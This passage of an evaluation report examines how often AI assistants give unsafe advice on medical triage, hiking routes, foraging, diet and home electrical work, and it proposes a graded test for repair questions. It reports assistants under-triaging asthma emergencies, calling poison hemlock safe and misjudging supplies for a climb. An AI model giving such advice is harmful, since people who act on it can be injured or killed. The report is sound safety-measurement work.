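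The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something such as cost or transport made it hard to get care. That gave 16 variants of each vignette and 960 answers. For each variant, ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department immediately. Three physicians had used published guidelines to set the correct choice.

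Only four of the vignettes were clear emergencies, and they covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In 33 of the 64 answers to these four, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

| Emergency | Under-triaged answers |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
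| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |

By the usual formula for correlated answers, the 64 answers give about as much information as six independent ones, because answers to the same vignette were so similar. The 64 answers are good evidence that ChatGPT Health mishandled this asthma case, but weak evidence about how it handles emergencies in general.

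In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer doubted that the vignettes resembled what consumers type, and thought that people in a true emergency were more likely to call an ambulance than to ask ChatGPT. Another questioned the small number of emergencies and the forced choice between four letters. In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and it got all 128 answers right. Pooling the two sets would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, but neither is a general rate, because the researchers chose which emergencies to include.

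The second reviewer still objected that the model wasn't truly being tested 960 times, because the variations had hardly changed the answers. One variation did affect borderline cases, where two levels of care were both reasonable. When friends or family played down the symptoms, the share of recommendations that changed rose from 3% to 13%. But only three of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lowest level of care that the physicians considered safe.

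Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably fare no better, because the vignettes gave ChatGPT Health clear and complete information. Real patients do leave things out, but an assistant can ask about what is missing, and in the test, ChatGPT Health was told not to ask questions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues repeated the test on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. They used one variant of each of the 60 vignettes and changed the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both. A physician checked that the reworded cases kept the same facts and urgency.

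| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, as in the first test | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters | 21% |

The higher rates in free text come partly from converting prose answers into lettered options. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two AI graders, told to score only the main recommendation, often recorded this as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the same models had to answer the same message by choosing a lettered option, they chose the emergency department every time.

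Whether that free-text advice is unsafe depends on how soon the patient checks. A patient who checks straight away gets to hospital about as fast as with the stricter advice, but waiting until the evening may delay them. A physician reviewed 23 of the free-text answers, many of them chosen because they were hard to classify, and rated 20 as clinically safe. The same physician doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department at once. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged answers in the original test, so much of the 52% depends on a standard that doctors dispute.

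The answer format doesn't always change the rate in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of answers when they had to pick a letter, and in 100% when they could write freely. Researchers therefore can't use a fixed correction to convert a multiple-choice result into a rate for ordinary conversations.

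### Older figures that still circulate

In April 2026 several news outlets reported that chatbots get about half of health questions wrong, for example in CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The reports were based on a paper by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, published in BMJ Open on April 14 and summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). The researchers put the same 50 questions to five chatbots, as Medical Brief's *Poll shows 50% of AI health query answers are problematic* explains, although some reports mention 250 questions.

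Two experts in each subject rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). But Tiller and colleagues had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or unsafe advice. One asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for treating cancer. The five subjects were cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, which the publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, describes as already prone to misinformation. The CIDRAP headline omits that qualification.

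The chatbots tested in February 2025 were also old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* gives the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from November 2022. Tiller told reporters that a problematic answer could harm someone who followed it. That harm could range from money wasted on an overrated supplement to death from bad advice about cancer treatment.

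Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, used more ordinary questions, such as how to treat a baby's high fever. Their HealthAdvice set contains 222 questions based on common internet searches about general medicine, children's health and women's health. They included only requests for advice, not information, because they thought these had the most potential for harm. From September to December 2024 they collected 888 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama (nearly always version 3.1). Fifteen physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

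The physicians tagged 5.0% of Claude's answers as unsafe, 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o, for example, suggested gently shaking a child's head to get modelling dough out of an ear, which could injure the child's neck or, in a baby, the brain. Several chatbots recommended giving infants water, which can kill them. These models are now about two years old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

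In this study, an answer is "unsafe" if something in it could harm a patient when the patient or a carer acts on it, which is close to the definition needed for estimating injuries. But the physicians had a separate tag for missing critical information, which they applied to 18% to 22% of each chatbot's answers. Some of those omissions were dangerous too. For instance, one answer about getting mucus out of a child's throat recommended water, soup and herbal tea without saying that they are unsafe for infants. Counting every dangerous omission as unsafe would probably raise the rates of unsafe answers.

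Only one physician graded each question, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. Agreement on safety varies widely between studies. The reviewers' kappa was 0.855 in the mouth-ulcer test, but only 0.44 to 0.50 among clinicians judging replies to patients in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria. Grading is probably easier with a list of agreed facts about one condition than with a broad mix of complaints.

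### Real conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected donated ChatGPT histories, so the questions came from real users. The AI grader rated about one in five health conversations as high-risk, but the rate varied greatly with the type of question. It was 40% to 48% for questions about existing conditions and their care, 33% to 40% for symptoms, and 8% to 12% for general health information. A test consisting only of symptom questions would therefore give several times the rate of a test on general information, even with the same assistant and grader.

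The high-risk band includes replies that scored 3 out of 7, which means "somewhat unsafe". Only 4% to 6% of conversations contained a reply with the lowest score, "highly dangerous".

The scoring rules may also have inflated the total. The grader had to give a 2 or 3 to any reply whose possible harm was severe enough, even if that harm was unlikely, although good safeguards could add a point. Some conversations may have scored badly because the illness was serious rather than because the advice was poor. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and could name a specific fault in each. This gives the scores some support, but people who look for a fault in a long conversation will often find one, and no clinicians graded the conversations.

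Longer conversations also give an assistant more chances to make a mistake. *TAF-MED* (2026) simulated users who said they intended to treat themselves. GPT-5.4's first reply was unsafe in 18% of 50 conversations, but 66% contained an unsafe reply at some point. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 16% and 44%. A test that stops after one reply can therefore miss most of the conversations that go wrong. *TAF-MED* tested whether the models would maintain their initial caution, so its results don't show how much risk an ordinary follow-up question adds.

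In the donated histories, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, even after Roy Chowdhury and Garimella adjusted for the type of question. It then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The researchers suggest that the rise may have occurred because newer models refuse less often and keep people talking longer. Longer conversations would raise the share even if individual replies were no riskier, because each conversation is rated by its worst reply.

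OpenAI reports an improvement since then. On June 18, 2026, it announced a 71% fall over two months in factual problems flagged by automated monitors that check real traffic. During those two months, it released GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users. The donated conversations end in February 2026, so both findings could be correct.

OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the severity of the problems, so the 71% fall doesn't show how many dangerous responses remain. The company also doesn't report how accurate the monitors are. If they still wrongly flag the same share of sound responses and catch the same share of faulty ones, factual problems have fallen by at least 71%, because a constant number of false flags would hide part of the improvement. But a monitor's error rates can change from one model to the next, and GPT-5.5 Instant may make mistakes that the monitors are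 worse at spotting.

AI can be poor at grading health answers. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* studied advice on rheumatic diseases. An AI grader judged that 45.0% of 6,291 answers fully followed medical guidelines, but its ratings of guideline adherence agreed only weakly with physicians' ratings. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for it, so it should be able to measure how often its monitors agree with physicians.

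### A trial with real patients

Even real conversations don't show whether the patient was harmed. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter looked for clinical trials that could show this and found that most used people pretending to be patients. Reiter points out that real patients care more about the answer and probably have their own ideas about what is wrong.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It tested AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before seeing a clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if a message from AMIE might cause harm.

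The physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations, which by the rule of three is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. They stepped in with a remark three times. Once they asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Once they corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Once they clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. That remark may have made up for an error of omission, and an unsupervised patient would not have heard it.

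The trial also excluded many of the people most at risk, including children, pregnant women and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Clinic staff had already judged that none of the patients needed emergency care. Patients never saw AMIE's treatment plans, although blinded evaluators found no significant difference in safety between those plans and the clinicians' own. After each chat, the supervising physician corrected any mistakes, and the patient had an appointment within days. The trial is good evidence that AMIE can take a medical history safely under those conditions, but it can't show how often people would be injured if they used a similar system alone at home.

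### Which figures can be multiplied by traffic

Draelos and colleagues estimated that chatbots give Americans more than two million unsafe medical answers a month. They multiplied the lowest unsafe rate in their test, 5%, by the estimated 43 million Americans who ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. By the same method, ChatGPT-5.5 would make 66 million major safety errors a week, based on its 3.3% error rate and the two billion health answers it may give each week.

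Neither total is sound, because the test questions are so different from the traffic. Health traffic includes insurance letters, exercise plans and requests to explain a word, while a third of the questions from Xiao and colleagues described emergencies. The 52% from the ChatGPT Health test applies to two conditions, and Tiller's 50% applies to questions designed to cause trouble. The rate from the donated histories is based on real use, but it counts conversations instead of answers, the volunteers were paid, and the accuracy of the AI grader is unknown. OpenAI's monitors cover the right traffic, but the company has published only how much their result changed.

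The tests make very low rates hard to believe. If about a fifth of ChatGPT's health answers are about the person's own symptoms or conditions, as with Microsoft's Copilot, an overall rate of one unsafe answer per million would require fewer than five unsafe answers per million to those questions. That is more than 6,000 times lower than the 3.3% that Xiao and colleagues measured. Everyday questions about symptoms are easier than the ones they tested, but surely not enough to explain so large a difference.

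A rate for one narrow type of question is more useful, because it can be multiplied by the number of real questions of that type. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the two billion weekly health answers goes to someone with a breathing emergency. If ChatGPT under-triages 8% of those 200,000 cases, 16,000 people a week get advice that is not urgent enough. The 8% comes from only four answers out of 50, so the true number could be between about 4,000 and 38,000, even if the test emergencies closely resemble real ones. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and only a company with access to the traffic can replace it with a real count.

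## What is known about outdoor, repair and food advice

Xiao and colleagues could measure how often ChatGPT under-triaged a breathing emergency because five clinicians had agreed in advance on what a good answer must contain. Such agreement would be harder to reach for a mountain route, a wild plant or a kitchen socket. The danger often depends on snow on the path, a feature the photograph doesn't show, or the age of the wiring, and a grader who sees only the chat may not know any of these. Much of the evidence comes from small tests and from news reports about people who got into trouble. Researchers can't calculate a rate from the news reports because nobody counts the people who planned a walk with an assistant and returned safely.

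### Three mountain rescues

In early July 2026, two Lithuanian hikers in Poland's Tatra mountains wanted a shortcut to the Valley of the Five Ponds. Lrytas' *Lietuvių žygis kalnuose baigėsi gelbėjimo operacija* (2026) quotes the mountain rescue service as saying that an AI had directed them across Świnicka Ławka, a narrow ledge about two-thirds of the way up a 350-metre rock face. According to WP Tech's *Tatry* (2026), experienced climbers with professional equipment can cross it fairly safely, but it can be very risky for ordinary tourists. The pair got stuck, and a helicopter flew them out unharmed. Both articles mention only "AI", while Mehrotra (2026), in *ChatGPT's hiking advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland*, names ChatGPT.

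The assistant's role is clearest in this case, because the rescuers traced the choice of the ledge to its advice. But the same advice could be sound for a group using ropes. A grader would need to know what the hikers had said about their experience and whether the assistant had asked about it.

ABC7 Chicago's *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) gives the sheriff's account of a rescue on Mount Shasta, in Northern California. Three novices camped at 8,400 feet (about 2,560 metres) and set off for the summit at 3 a.m. on Sunday, August 30. They got there at 7 p.m. and started down in the dark. One fell and injured his knee, and the group then strayed into a steep canyon, where they spent the night before climbing rangers reached them. They said they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for the route and the packing list. The sheriff's office said Gemini had advised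 them to bring far less food and water than they needed.

The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua adds that the group also used YouTube and the hiking app AllTrails, and that Gemini had estimated eight hours for a climb that took 16. If the estimate had been right, they would have reached the top at 11 a.m., an hour before the turnaround time the sheriff's office advises. By noon they could tell the estimate was wrong, but they kept climbing for another seven hours. The knee injury happened on a descent in the dark, which turning back earlier would probably have avoided. If Gemini never mentioned a turnaround time, that omission may have mattered more than the missing water.

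*AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) quotes Nick Meyers of the US Forest Service, whose team responded to the call. Meyers credited the three with doing some research, which many visitors don't do, but added, "I think they kind of turned their brains off."

In the third case, the first reports probably overstated the assistant's role. On October 7, Haro (2026) reported in *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had sent a 16-year-old off course on Crown Mountain, near Vancouver. Two days later, in *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* (2026), Haro reported that the teenager said he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and AllTrails, used Claude mostly to work out what to pack, and taken a wrong turn onto an unmarked route.

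A Chinese summary of a New York Times report, 凤凰网's *16岁少年用Claude规划登山路线被困悬崖，事后表示不责怪AI* (2026), gives Claude a larger role. It says the 16-year-old used Claude to look for a new route up a mountain he had climbed before, then mistook the Widowmaker Arete, which usually requires ropes, for Crown Couloir, the gully he meant to climb. If this account is right, Claude may have suggested the gully, but the teenager got stuck because he missed it. A grader would still have to decide whether the gully was a reasonable suggestion for someone his age.

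| Rescue | Assistant's reported part | Hikers' own part | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatra mountains, July 2026 | Choosing the ledge | Wanting a shortcut and going out onto the ledge | None |
| Mount Shasta, August 2026 | Too little food and water, and an eight-hour estimate | Climbing on after noon and descending in the dark | Injured knee |
| Crown Mountain, October 2026 | Packing advice, perhaps also the intended route | Taking a wrong turn and continuing upwards | None reported |

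An injury counts as excess if it would not have happened under the baseline, even if the hikers were partly to blame. The Shasta case therefore depends on whether the three hikers would have gone at all, carried more water or turned back earlier if they had used only AllTrails and YouTube. Hikers also get lost when using other tools. The British consumer organisation Which? found that lost hikers who had used AllTrails, Komoot or Maps.me had repeatedly called out the mountain rescue team in Keswick, in England's Lake District.

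Two further cases come from the OECD's database of AI incidents, which includes AI-written summaries. *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT* (2025) describes two people near Vancouver who were not equipped for snow. *AI Hiking Recommendation Leads to Rescue of Unprepared Hiker in Zhejiang* (2026) describes a man who followed a chatbot's suggestion to climb a peak in eastern China. According to the summary, the chatbot did not warn him about the difficulty or the equipment he needed, and he was injured and trapped.

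The five rescues include only two reported injuries. The Tatra case scores "none" on a scale of actual injury, although a fall from the ledge could easily have been fatal. The case should therefore be included in a study of unsafe answers but not in a count of injuries.

### Checking a route against the day's weather

The Polish travel journalist Agnieszka Kaszuba tried a similar request for WP Turystyka's *Wklepali trasę w telefon i ruszyli w góry* (2026), asking Gemini to plan a day's hike in the Slovak Tatras in November. The plan covered 14 to 15 kilometres in five to six hours, starting at 8 a.m., with stops at a lake and a mountain hut. It also allowed for seasonal trail closures and a break in the cable car service.

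Kaszuba, who knew the area, thought Gemini's walking times suited summer and estimated that the same route would take almost eight hours on snow and ice, without rests. A walker relying on Gemini's times would expect to be down by early afternoon. By Kaszuba's estimate, they would finish at about 4 p.m. at the earliest, after sunset. The Slovak rescue service was also rating conditions as poor and warning of very strong wind higher up.

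A grader with only the text and a summer guidebook might have passed this plan. The panel needs to know the conditions on the day the question was asked to grade it properly, so a test of route advice should save the weather forecast, the avalanche bulletin and the list of closed trails with each answer. Doctors rarely have this problem, because the right dose of paracetamol for a child doesn't change with the season.

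Other informal tests suggest that the quality of ChatGPT's advice depends on the route as well as the season. Futurism's *Wrong Trail* reports that Stephen Hui, who wrote a guidebook to hikes in British Columbia, tried ChatGPT and found its directions decent on popular trails but weaker on obscure ones. In ExplorersWeb's *When ChatGPT Plans Your Trek*, a hiker asked ChatGPT how much food and fuel to take on Greenland's Arctic Circle Trail, and it suggested 6 to 8 kilograms of food and one 230-gram gas canister. On an 11-day version of the trek, the hiker had taken 7 kilograms of food, one such canister and a smaller spare. ChatGPT's estimate was good, but it left out the spare, which a hiker would need if the first canister failed.

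A test that used only famous trails would therefore underestimate the danger. Each of these trials also consisted of a few questions from one person who already knew enough to spot a mistake. The trials are useful for designing a larger test but not for estimating a rate.

### First aid

*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more formally, using vignettes of five emergencies, some of which could happen outdoors: drowning, an animal bite, an opioid overdose, a lightning strike and frostbite. The researchers ran each vignette three times with each model and scored the answers from 0 (incorrect or unsafe) to 2 (entirely correct).

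| Average score out of 2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Triage | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| First-aid advice | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Completeness | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Consistency | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Safety scores were between 1.9 and 2.0. With 15 answers per model, an average of 1.9 could mean that one or two answers were incomplete, or that 14 were perfect and one was unsafe. Even the perfect scores are weak evidence, because a model that got all 15 diagnoses right could still have a true error rate as high as 18% on similar emergencies. If repeating a vignette adds no information, each model has only five results, and the limit rises to 45%.

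*ChatGPT, Can You Help Me Save My Child's Life?* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could support bystanders waiting for an ambulance for a child, and found a similar gap between naming a problem and dealing with it. ChatGPT usually gave the right diagnosis but failed to give safe support in nearly half the cases. Those models are long out of date, but graders should still score the instructions separately from the diagnosis.

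Neither study covers choosing a route or digging someone out of an avalanche. Ordinary first aid advice is also meant for situations where help is near. Warm water is the right treatment for a frostbitten foot at home, but it can make the injury worse a day's walk from the road, because tissue that thaws and freezes again suffers more damage. A wilderness version of the test would have to state how far away help is, what the party is carrying and whether the phone works, though some vignettes should leave these details out to test whether the assistant asks for them.

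### Wild plants and mushrooms

Misidentifying a foraged plant even once can be fatal. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe* describes a woman who sent ChatGPT a photograph of a plant on her property. ChatGPT identified it as carrot tops. When she asked whether it was poison hemlock, ChatGPT said it wasn't, because it had no hollow stems with purple blotches. According to the article, the photograph clearly showed both features. Google Lens, an image-search tool, identified the plant as hemlock, and so did ChatGPT when she tried the photograph again on another device.

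The article opens by saying that she ate the plant, but the events it then describes are a near miss, so the case shouldn't count as a poisoning. One retry is also too few to estimate the error rate. With one wrong answer and one right one, the chance of a wrong answer to that photograph could be anywhere between about 1% and 99%.

*Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, an article Drummond wrote for a US poison centre's health system, reports an actual poisoning. An older man in Japan didn't want to wait for botanical advice, and an AI told him that the mushrooms he had picked were edible. He grilled them and was vomiting within 30 minutes. Drummond doesn't name the mushroom or the assistant. The article also states as fact that ChatGPT told the bromide patient his substitution was a good choice, though his own doctors could not establish this. The mushroom story may also have been simplified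 in retelling, so anyone counting such cases should look for the original medical or public-health report.

Photographs make grading harder because they can leave out details needed to identify what they show. Telling a deadly mushroom from an edible one may require the base of the stem, the smell or the colour of the spores, and a picture taken from above shows none of these. The correct answer in that case is that nobody can tell from the photograph. An assistant that guesses "edible" and happens to be right has still given an unsafe answer, since the deadly species could have looked the same in the picture. A grader who has only the photograph can't check the identification either.

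A sound test would use photographs that ordinary foragers took, from good and bad angles, of mushrooms that a mycologist has examined. Its main result should be the share of poisonous mushrooms that the assistant calls edible. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because a tool that gets 95% of names right might make only harmless mistakes or might miss every death cap. Even if the assistant called none of 300 deadly mushrooms edible, its true rate of such errors could still be 1%, by the rule of three.

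The researchers would then have to weight the result by how often people actually photograph each species. If 1 in 100 of the mushrooms people ask about is deadly, and the assistant calls 2% of the deadly ones edible, 1 in 5,000 identifications is potentially fatal.

### Diets, babies and preserved food

Diet advice is closer to medicine and easier to test, because there are often guidelines to grade it against. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* examined 276 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for people with diabetes who fast during Ramadan. Of these, 77% fully followed the international guideline, 12% followed it in part, and 11% (30 answers) conflicted with it or were clinically unsafe. The 11% is not a rate of dangerous answers, because 91% of all answers got the highest safety rating, including at least four of the 30. ChatGPT was slightly more accurate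 in Arabic than in English, while the reverse was true of Gemini.

The widely reported test by Tiller and colleagues is less informative. According to CIDRAP, they asked each of the five chatbots only ten loaded questions about nutrition, for a total of 50 answers.

*The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model (LLM) artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots* has a more careful design. One person entered the questions, and two others rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The researchers deleted the chat history, switched off the chatbots' memory and started a new chat for every question. These steps kept one answer from influencing the next, but they also mean the study can't show whether an assistant would change its advice about protein supplements for an athlete who had mentioned a kidney problem a week earlier.

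Missing details about the user are a particular problem with supplements. Drummond takes iron on a doctor's advice, and points out that the same tablets could harm a three-year-old. Poison-centre staff ask for the caller's age, weight and medical conditions. Drummond thinks AI models don't reliably ask even whether the patient is a child.

Babies need the strictest standard, because advice that is harmless for everyone else can kill them. Draelos and colleagues found several chatbots recommending water for infants, but their figures combine children's health with general medicine, so there is no separate rate for feeding. A test of feeding advice could use pairs of questions that differ only in the child's age, such as whether honey is good for a cough at six months, when it can cause botulism, and at six years. If the question doesn't give the child's age, a safe answer has to ask for it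 or state the age limit.

In home canning, the hidden detail is the kitchen's altitude. The spores that cause botulism survive boiling, so vegetables and meat need the higher temperature of a pressure canner. The canner needs a higher gauge pressure in Denver than at sea level to reach that temperature. An answer that accurately copies the sea-level figure from an official table is still unsafe for a reader in Denver. Graders could easily check for this by asking the assistant about each recipe at several altitudes, sometimes without saying where the cook lives.

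### Repairs and cleaning

Dangerous repair advice is often correct except for a missing step. Someone who follows every instruction for fitting a light can die because the answer left out how to check that the wires aren't live. Other mistakes take effect later and hurt other people. A loose connection can start a fire months afterwards, and a badly fitted gas boiler can fill a bedroom with carbon monoxide. Because the light or radiator works, the person who did the job has no reason to connect the injury with the advice.

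Some of these hazards are much easier to grade than others. Bleach gives off toxic gas wherever it is mixed with ammonia or an acidic cleaner, so a chemist could list the forbidden mixtures and check answers against the list. The only difficulty is that people ask about brands, and the assistant has to know what each product contains.

Ladder advice is harder to grade because the main error is omitting a warning, and most people already know that a ladder can slip. If graders fail every answer about clearing gutters that doesn't say to set the ladder on firm ground, they may record a high rate of unsafe answers but very few injuries that a warning would have prevented. They could instead require a warning only where the job adds a danger the user may not expect, such as an overhead power line. A similar rule for power tools would require an answer to explain how a saw can kick back towards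 the user, but not to say that saws are sharp.

*SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022), an early test of everyday physical dangers, came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. It paired safe and physically harmful advice for real-life situations. The harmful advice was not openly violent, so a model needed common sense to recognise the danger. The best models of the time could produce unsafe text and had difficulty rejecting unsafe advice, but those results don't apply to current assistants. The paired design is also better suited to catching harmful advice than omissions.

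The consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. It had its experts assess the answers, and considered some of them risky. None of the questions were about repairs. Neither Which? nor SafeText gives a rate of unsafe answers about wiring, gas, ladders or power tools for today's assistants. Consumer organisations test ladders and drills, so they would be well placed to test advice about using them.

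News reports can't make up for the missing data. A sheriff or rescue service issues a public statement after a rescue, but a person who gets a shock in the kitchen may tell nobody, and hospital staff who treat the burn have little reason to ask about a chatbot. So the larger number of stories about hikers doesn't show that route advice is more dangerous than wiring advice.

### A test for home electrical questions

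Electrical work would make a good first subject for a repair test, since a mistake can kill and qualified graders are easy to find. The test could run as follows:

1. The researchers collect 600 questions from people who plan to do a job themselves. A company would draw them from production traffic, and outsiders could use public chats and repair forums.
2. An electrician writes two fact sheets for each question, covering the country, the age of the house, the wiring and what the user has already switched off. The obvious instructions are safe under one sheet and dangerous under the other.
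3. A person or an AI model plays the user, and reveals a fact only if the assistant asks for it. Each question uses one of its two sheets, chosen at random.
4. A panel rates the possible actions for each question and sheet from 1 to 9 before anyone sees an answer.
5. The panel then labels each whole conversation as safe or unsafe, without knowing which assistant wrote it.

Suppose someone wants to replace a double light switch in a hallway. Under the first fact sheet, one circuit breaker cuts the power to the whole switch. Under the second, the upstairs lights are on another circuit, so half of the switch stays live when that breaker is off. The advice "Turn off the breaker for the hall light" is enough in the first house but could kill someone in the second. An answer that also explains how to test every wire before touching it is safe in both houses, even if the assistant never asks about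 the circuits.

About a third of the questions should come with photographs. The electrician can build the wiring on a training board and let amateurs photograph it with their phones. The panel then knows what every wire does, including any the photographs don't show.

The panel for each country needs two electricians who work there and someone who teaches the subject to beginners. They should also rate leaving the job alone, which is a poor choice if, for example, a socket smells of burning. To check the graders, the researchers can include 30 good answers among the real ones, with one vital step removed from each. If the panel catches only 24, it is probably missing about a fifth of such omissions in the real answers too.

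The 600 questions should not follow the traffic exactly, because most of them would then be about extension leads. With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

| Type of question | Share of real questions | Conversations graded | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension leads, heaters and chargers | 60% | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Replacing sockets, switches and lights | 30% | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| New circuits and fuse boxes | 10% | 200 | 30 (15%) |

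Altogether, 42 of the 600 conversations are unsafe, or 7%. Weighted by the share of real questions, the rate is

*0.60 × 1% + 0.30 × 5% + 0.10 × 15% = 3.6%*

with a 95% interval of roughly 2.3% to 4.9%. Outsiders who don't know the shares should report the three rates separately.

Graders need to treat severity differently here than in medicine, because the same electrical mistake can cause anything from a tingle to death, depending on whether the person's hands are damp or which path the current takes through the body. For each unsafe conversation, graders could estimate how 1,000 injuries from that mistake would be distributed across the severity scale, and separately record the chance that the mistake causes any injury. The last column gives an invented example for someone who changes a ceiling light with the power on.

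| Severity | Electrical injury | Out of 1,000 injuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | A tingle with no after-effects | not counted |
| Mild | Brief pain or a small burn that needs first aid at most | 900 |
| Moderate | A burn, or a fall after a shock, that needs hospital treatment | 80 |
| Severe | Major burns, lasting disability or a cardiac arrest that the person survives | 15 |
| Death | Fatal shock, fall or fire | 5 |

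Electricians have little experience of injuries on this scale, so their estimates will be rough, especially for deaths. Accident records can correct them if enough entries describe the mistake.

In the last check, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, volunteers who have never done the job can follow a sample of the answers on a training board that carries a harmless voltage. A lamp lights up whenever they touch a wire that would be live at home. If it lights up while they are using an answer that the panel passed, either the panel missed a danger or the volunteers didn't follow the instructions.

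## Whether people act on what they are told

Volunteers at a training board have agreed to follow the answer they get, but people at home can ignore it. An unsafe answer leads to an injury only if the person who gets it believes it, understands it, has the materials and isn't stopped before acting. If an assistant tells a parent to give ten times the right dose of paracetamol, the parent may decide to give none, ask a pharmacist or read the right dose on the bottle. The other parent may object, or the bottle may not hold enough, though nothing like this stopped the man with bromism in time.

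How often wrong advice causes injury depends partly on whether the same people skip every check that would catch the error. Suppose an assistant tells parents to give too high a dose of a medicine, 80% of parents would check the label, 80% would ask someone else, and either step would expose the error. If the two habits were unrelated, 4% of parents would do neither and give the overdose, but if the same parents skipped both, 20% would. Researchers who measure how often parents skip each check and multiply the rates could therefore underestimate the injuries fivefold.

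Obstacles such as missing materials or warning labels work best against errors of commission, where the person has to do something unusual. After an error of omission, the person may only have to carry on as before. If parents are told that their child's meningitis is a cold, they need no materials to follow the advice, and no label contradicts it. What people already know is their main protection against omissions. For example, someone who always tests a wire before touching it will do so even if the answer leaves out that step.

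### Injuries that begin with a safe answer

People can also be hurt after an answer that a grader would rightly pass. A parent who reads "teaspoon" and uses a tablespoon gives three times the dose. Someone in severe pain may take "go to hospital if it gets worse" as permission to wait until morning. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice on how urgently patients need care, cites a 2006 finding that 36% of US adults had basic or below-basic health literacy. Such readers may respond to ambiguous advice by going to hospital needlessly or staying away when they should go.

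In other cases the question leaves out a key fact. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for most adults with a sore back, but not for someone with a stomach ulcer they haven't mentioned. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Zada and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT-4 incomplete questions like the ones people ask when diagnosing themselves. Expert and non-expert evaluators both judged only 31% of the 94 answers correct. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone was harmed, and the model is now old.

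Because safe answers are so common, misunderstandings could cause more injuries than unsafe answers do. If 1 answer in 10,000 is unsafe, and readers dangerously misunderstand 1 safe answer in 1,000, a million answers include 100 unsafe ones and about 1,000 dangerous misunderstandings. The original product counts only the unsafe answers, so a full estimate needs a second one:

*injuries from safe answers = safe answers × chance of a dangerous misunderstanding × chance the person acts on it × chance an injury follows × chance it would not have happened otherwise*

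If a careful adviser would have asked about ulcers, the grader should record an error of omission instead. Otherwise researchers could count the same injury in both products.

### A trial with people who pretended to be ill

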